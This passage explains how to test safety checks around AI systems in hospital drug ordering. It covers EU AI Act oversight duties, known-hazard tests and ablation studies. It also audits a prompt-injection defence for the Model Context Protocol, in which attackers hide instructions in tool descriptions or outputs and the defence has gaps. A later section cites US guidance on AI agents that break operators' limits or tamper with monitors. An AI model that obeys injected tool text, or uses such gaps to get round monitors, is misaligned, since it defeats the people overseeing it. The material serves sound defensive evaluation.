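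The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific about who controls a particular check. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires robustness, which developers may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans, and resistance to outsiders who try to alter how the system behaves. These duties take effect in stages that depend on the type of system, so a builder should check the current version of the Act for the date that applies to the product. A hospital could provide the required stop button and still give the wrong person control of the veto's off switch. The button stops the whole system, whereas switching off the veto leaves the system running without that protection.

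## Testing that the veto runs and that its verdict is obeyed

A hospital's veto can fail to stop an unsafe order even if the hospital strictly controls who can switch it off. A software update may have emptied the veto's list of rules, or the ordering software may receive a "block" and send the order anyway. There is no bypass permit for these failures, because nobody switched the veto off.

"The veto works" combines four claims, and evidence for one says little about the others:

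| Claim | Evidence that falls short | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| The veto is installed | A design document | Compare a fingerprint of the live software and rules with the approved version |
| It is running | A green light on a dashboard | Submit a test order and check that a fresh verdict on that order comes back |
| It returns the right verdict | Accuracy on the supplier's examples | Run it on hazardous and safe doses with known answers, including the specialist model's own errors |
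| The ordering software obeys it | A log full of "block" verdicts | Look for the blocked orders at the pharmacy |

The fingerprint has to cover the veto's thresholds and any model it uses, as well as its program. Parallax, the AI assistant described earlier, starts without its trained classifier if the user never downloaded it, so an inventory that listed only the veto module would not show that the classifier was missing.

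Testing whether the pipeline obeys the veto's verdict takes no medical judgement. A tester replaces the veto with a dummy that returns each possible response in turn: "allow", "block", "refer", a misspelled verdict, an "allow" for a different order, an "allow" that arrives late, and nothing at all. Only a valid "allow" should release the order. The test takes seconds, so the hospital can repeat it after every software update.

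The hospital can also check whether the pipeline obeys the veto on real orders. Each night, a program compares the orders that reached the pharmacy with the "allow" verdicts in the veto's log. An order with no matching "allow" either bypassed the veto or went out despite its verdict. This comparison covers every order, but it can't find a hazardous dose that the veto wrongly allowed.

### Sending known hazards through the whole pipeline

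Each component can pass its own test even when the connection between two of them is wrong. For example, the ordering software might send a dose in milligrams to a veto that expects micrograms. The hospital therefore needs to run some known hazardous cases through the whole system, from the patient's record to the pharmacy.

These tests are safest to run on a copy of the live system, with fictional patients and a pharmacy queue that records orders without dispensing anything. Testers can use records for which the specialist model has previously proposed hazardous orders, but a new version of the model may no longer make those mistakes. They should therefore also insert hazardous doses directly at the model's output, which tests every later stage regardless of what the model does. Each hazardous order needs a safe counterpart, such as a normal dose of the same drug for the same patient, because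 a veto that blocked everything would pass a test containing only hazardous orders.

A copy can differ from the live system in a setting that matters, such as `veto_required`. A few test orders should therefore run in the live system too, for a fictional patient whose orders the pharmacy discards. The pharmacy must discard them only after the veto has checked them, and the veto must have no special rule for that patient. Someone also has to check the discard rule, since it would throw away a real order that a doctor filed under the test patient by mistake.

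### How many trials are enough?

If a veto has a miss rate of $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 trials produce no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 0.99%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. The limit is 9.5% after 30 trials with no misses and 0.1% after 3,000. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

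The dosing contract allows a miss rate of up to 10% on its agreed test set. To show that the rate is below 10% for similar cases in general, 29 trials without a miss would be enough, but a veto whose true miss rate is 10% has only about a 5% chance of passing. In a test of 300 hazardous doses, the hospital could accept no more than about 21 misses, or 7%, so a veto would still have to be clearly better than the limit to pass.

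The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred metformin overdoses with different patient names test one rule 300 times. The result also applies only to cases like those tested, so a clean run on excessive doses is not evidence that the veto catches allergy conflicts. Nor can the calculation use a clean rerun of the same cases after developers have fixed the rules, such as the rerun of Parallax's 280 attacks.

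### Failures that nobody notices

If the system fails closed, staff soon notice when the veto crashes, because orders stop. A silent failure is harder to notice because orders continue. For example, an update might load an empty rules file, so that no dose breaks a rule and the veto allows every order. The fault then lasts until someone tests the veto or investigates an injury.

Suppose silent failures happen $\lambda$ times a year on average, and the hospital tests the veto every $T$ years and repairs it immediately. A failure is about equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval. The share of time for which the veto is down is roughly

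$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

For one silent failure a year, this gives:

| Test interval | Average length of a failure | Share of time down |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 to 7 weeks | About 12% |
| One month | 15 days | About 4% |
| One week | 3.5 days | About 1% |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.14% |

If hazards arrive at a steady rate, the off-time formula implies that about 42 of 200 hazardous doses would pass with quarterly tests and just over 20 with daily tests.

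A daily test helps only with the faults it can detect. Suppose it finds 90% of silent failures and the other 10% go undetected until a full test once a year. The failures it finds add about 0.12% to the downtime, while the rest add about 5%. The hospital can reduce this downtime by changing the test orders each day. With 600 rules and 20 test orders a day, it could test every rule once a month.

### Removing a check to see what it contributed

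A veto can pass all these tests and still add little if the specialist model rarely proposes the hazards the veto blocks. An ablation measures how much the veto adds by running the same cases with and without it, as NRT-Bench did for its safety adviser.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, tested FITTER, a system that writes exercise plans for people who have had cancer or a stroke. FITTER first lists safety limits for each patient based on their health conditions and medicines. A language model's review can add limits but can't remove any. Five language-model agents, each given the limits, then write the plan. Finally, fixed rules audit the finished plan and correct whatever breaks a limit. The audit screens plans as a veto would, but repairs them instead of blocking them.

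The ablation used the records of 300 people with cancer:

| Version | Plans with no detected violation | Plans with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.0% | 3 |
| Without guideline retrieval | 82.0% | 54 |
| Without the model-based review | 76.3% | 71 |
| Without the rule-based audit | 62.0% | 114 |

The agents still received the safety limits in the version without the audit, but 38% of their plans broke at least one, so giving agents the limits did not remove the need to enforce them.

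The gain of 37 percentage points may not carry over to other systems, because the audit may have been correcting problems that the rest of FITTER introduced. With a single prompt and without FITTER's agents or audit, the same language model produced plans with no detected violation for 303 of 400 patients (300 with cancer and 100 with stroke). Even if all 100 stroke plans were among those 303, at least 203 of the 300 cancer plans (68%) had no detected violation, compared with 62% for FITTER without its audit.

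### Using a model as the judge

Another language model judged whether each FITTER plan contained a violation, using the plan and the list of safety limits but not the patient's record. The audit had just enforced the same list, so the judge was checking whether the audit had enforced it correctly, not whether the list was complete. The drop suggests that the judge still used the limits from the model-based review when it scored the version without that review. If so, it penalised plans for breaking limits that the agents had never received.

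Clinicians reviewed 80 plans from the full system and rated 51 (64%) free of safety concerns, 27 partly so and 2 unsafe, while the model judge passed 98.5% of all 400 plans. The samples and rating scales differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the judge's error. But the clinicians raised risks that the list had missed, such as drug use recorded only in free text and the lower heart rate that beta-blockers cause during exercise. Li and colleagues therefore treat 98.5% as the rate at which plans conform to the list, not as an estimate of clinical safety. No clinician rated the ablated versions, so it is unknown how much the audit improves clinical safety.

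The hazards a judge overlooks distort the estimated miss rate more when the veto overlooks them too. Suppose a judge overlooks half of all hazardous doses at random. At the hospital, it would recognise 90 of the 180 doses the veto blocked and 10 of the 20 it missed, so the estimated miss rate would still be 10%. A judge that used the veto's dose table might recognise all 180 blocked doses but only 5 of the missed ones. The estimate would then fall to 2.7%, although the veto had not improved.

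A hospital that uses a model judge should give it the patient's record and a reference that the veto doesn't use. The hospital can plant known errors in safe orders to measure how many the judge misses, and have pharmacists recheck a random sample of the orders the judge passed.

### A safety score that had to fall

*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 invented lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. A checker must label the treatment as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given. The paper's rule-based checker has an abstention module that refers doubtful cases to an oncologist.

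Removing the abstention module left the checker's accuracy at 91.2%, but its safety score fell from 92.4 to 78.7. The score, which runs from 0 to 100, is

$$100\,(0.30A + 0.20F + 0.20M + 0.15W + 0.10V + 0.05C)$$

Here $A$ is the share of unsupported treatments that the checker did not endorse, and $F$ is the F1 score of its referrals. Each of the other four is the share of one kind of case that the checker did not label "supported": cases with missing information ($M$), the wrong drug ($W$), an unsupported genetic finding ($V$) or a missing caveat ($C$).

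Five of the six terms depend only on the labels, which the abstention module doesn't change. The full checker had a referral F1 of 0.688, which contributed 13.8 points. Without the module there are no referrals, so $F$ is zero, and the loss of those points accounts for the whole drop, apart from rounding. The drop could have been predicted from the formula without running the experiment, and it isn't evidence that patients would come to more harm.

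The unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the module is useless either, because accuracy measures only whether the labels are right. It would also stay at 91.2% if a hospital disconnected the checker from its ordering software.

The weights also allow the safety score to stay high when many labels are wrong. When Ashrafi and colleagues removed a rule about patients in poor general condition, the checker got 56 more labels wrong, but its safety score fell by only 4.6 points. A checker that labelled every treatment "unsupported" would score at least 80, because it would get full marks on every term of the score except referrals. That is higher than the real checker scored with only its abstention module removed, even though the hypothetical checker would get only 36% of the labels right and never approve a treatment.

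Two oncologists also labelled 50 of the cases. One agreed with every benchmark label and the other with 34, including 19 of the 20 unsupported treatments but only 1 of the 10 cases with insufficient information. Clear errors therefore make better known-answer tests than borderline cases, which a hospital would need several reviewers to label.

### Auditing a defence one decision at a time

The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. An attacker can hide instructions to the model in a tool's description or output. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own system for catching such instructions before the model reads them. CASCADE allows a text, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. They ran it on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious, and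 examined the record of each decision.

In one evaluation, the rule engine tested alone was not the one inside the pipeline, because the test script had loaded the two from different files. On the same texts, the engine tested alone flagged 2,216 and the one in the pipeline flagged 3,707. The difference was greatest for harmless texts, of which the first engine flagged 6% and the second 53%. A test report on the first engine would have been accurate but irrelevant to the installed system, and nothing in the documentation or the summary figures revealed the mix-up.

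A flag from the rule engine was not a verdict. A later stage combined it with other signals, and the 3,707 flagged texts ended up as follows:

| Final decision, without the optional review model | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 24 | 0.6% |
| Sent to a person for review | 2,856 | 77.0% |
| Allowed | 827 | 22.3% |

Of the allowed texts, 750 were harmless, so the later stage was mostly right to overrule the engine. The other 77 were malicious.

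Over all 5,000 texts, the pipeline allowed 1,525, sent 3,424 for review and blocked 51. Its published performance depends on whether "review" counts as a block:

| | Review counts as a block | Only "block" counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious texts caught | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Share of harmless texts caught | 11.70% | 1.51% |

Both columns describe the same run, but the software that receives the verdict determines which one describes the protection. If the software holds each text until a person decides, and that person decides correctly, the first column is right. If it logs "review" and carries on, the second is right. Neither column includes the time needed to review the held texts, which would be about 171 hours for the 3,424 texts at three minutes each.

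A rule was supposed to block any text whose combined score reached a threshold, but it blocked 24 texts among the first 48 and none afterwards. The thresholds came from a component with a warm-up period of 50 requests. The pipeline blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but sent identical copies to review later. Anyone testing the rule straight after start-up would have seen it work, so a hospital should repeat its test orders after the system has been running for a while.

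The other 27 blocks came from a filter meant for the tools' output, but the pipeline had applied it to the first 100 characters of the input. The filter reacts to words such as "password", and it blocked 23 harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

A further run added a local language model to review some of the uncertain texts. The model changed 1,492 reviews into blocks, 1,443 on malicious texts and 49 on harmless ones, which cut the share of texts waiting for a person from 68.5% to 38.6%. If review counts as a block, this change is hidden, because the results are identical with and without the model. The model gave different verdicts on identical texts in 23 of 360 groups of copies.

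The test set was also easier than you would expect from its size. Two-thirds of the texts were another text inside one of five standard wrappers, and each wrapper appeared only with malicious texts or only with harmless ones. A rule that checked only the wrapper would catch 73% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, which is better than the engine did when tested alone. The 5,000 texts contained at most 1,286 independent cases. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline flagged 86% of the malicious ones and 21% of the harmless ones, counting those it sent for review.

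The figures are weak evidence about other defences because they come from one system, which its developers had tuned on the same texts. The audit is most useful as a warning about test reports. The first version of the paper presented the results of the rule engine alone as those of the complete system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş corrected this by running the system again, but in their second version they still overlooked the difference between the two rule engines, which they found only when they compared the records of individual decisions.

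### What an assessor should ask for

The paper ends with a ten-item checklist for reports on multi-stage detectors. Combined with the four claims about a veto, it suggests that an assessor should ask for:

- fingerprints of every component in the live system and in the tested one
- a sample of individual decisions, with the input each stage received, the score and threshold behind the verdict, and what the executor then did
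- the number of "allow", "refer" and "block" verdicts, the share of blocks that were correct, and what reviewers did with the referrals
- the date and result of every known-hazard test, including failures and how long repairs took
- the source of the test cases, the number that are independent, and whether anyone used them to tune the veto
- any ablation results, with evidence that only one component changed

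The log of what reached the pharmacy should come from the pharmacy. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that an agent's account of its actions is only a claim and that the log of the system it acted on is better evidence. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the argument applies equally to ordering software that reports whether it obeyed the veto.

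US agencies have begun to recommend similar tests. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' limits without instruction. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that people and AI systems try to defeat the controls and monitors before an operator deploys them. Operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

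The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they can also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A hospital could adopt the restart check by running its hazardous test orders after every outage, update and bypass. An assessor can also ask for those results.

Even complete records describe the system only at the time they were made. The assessor should also bring new test orders, some hazardous and some safe, submit them without notice to a system that has been running for several days, and check which ones reach the pharmacy.
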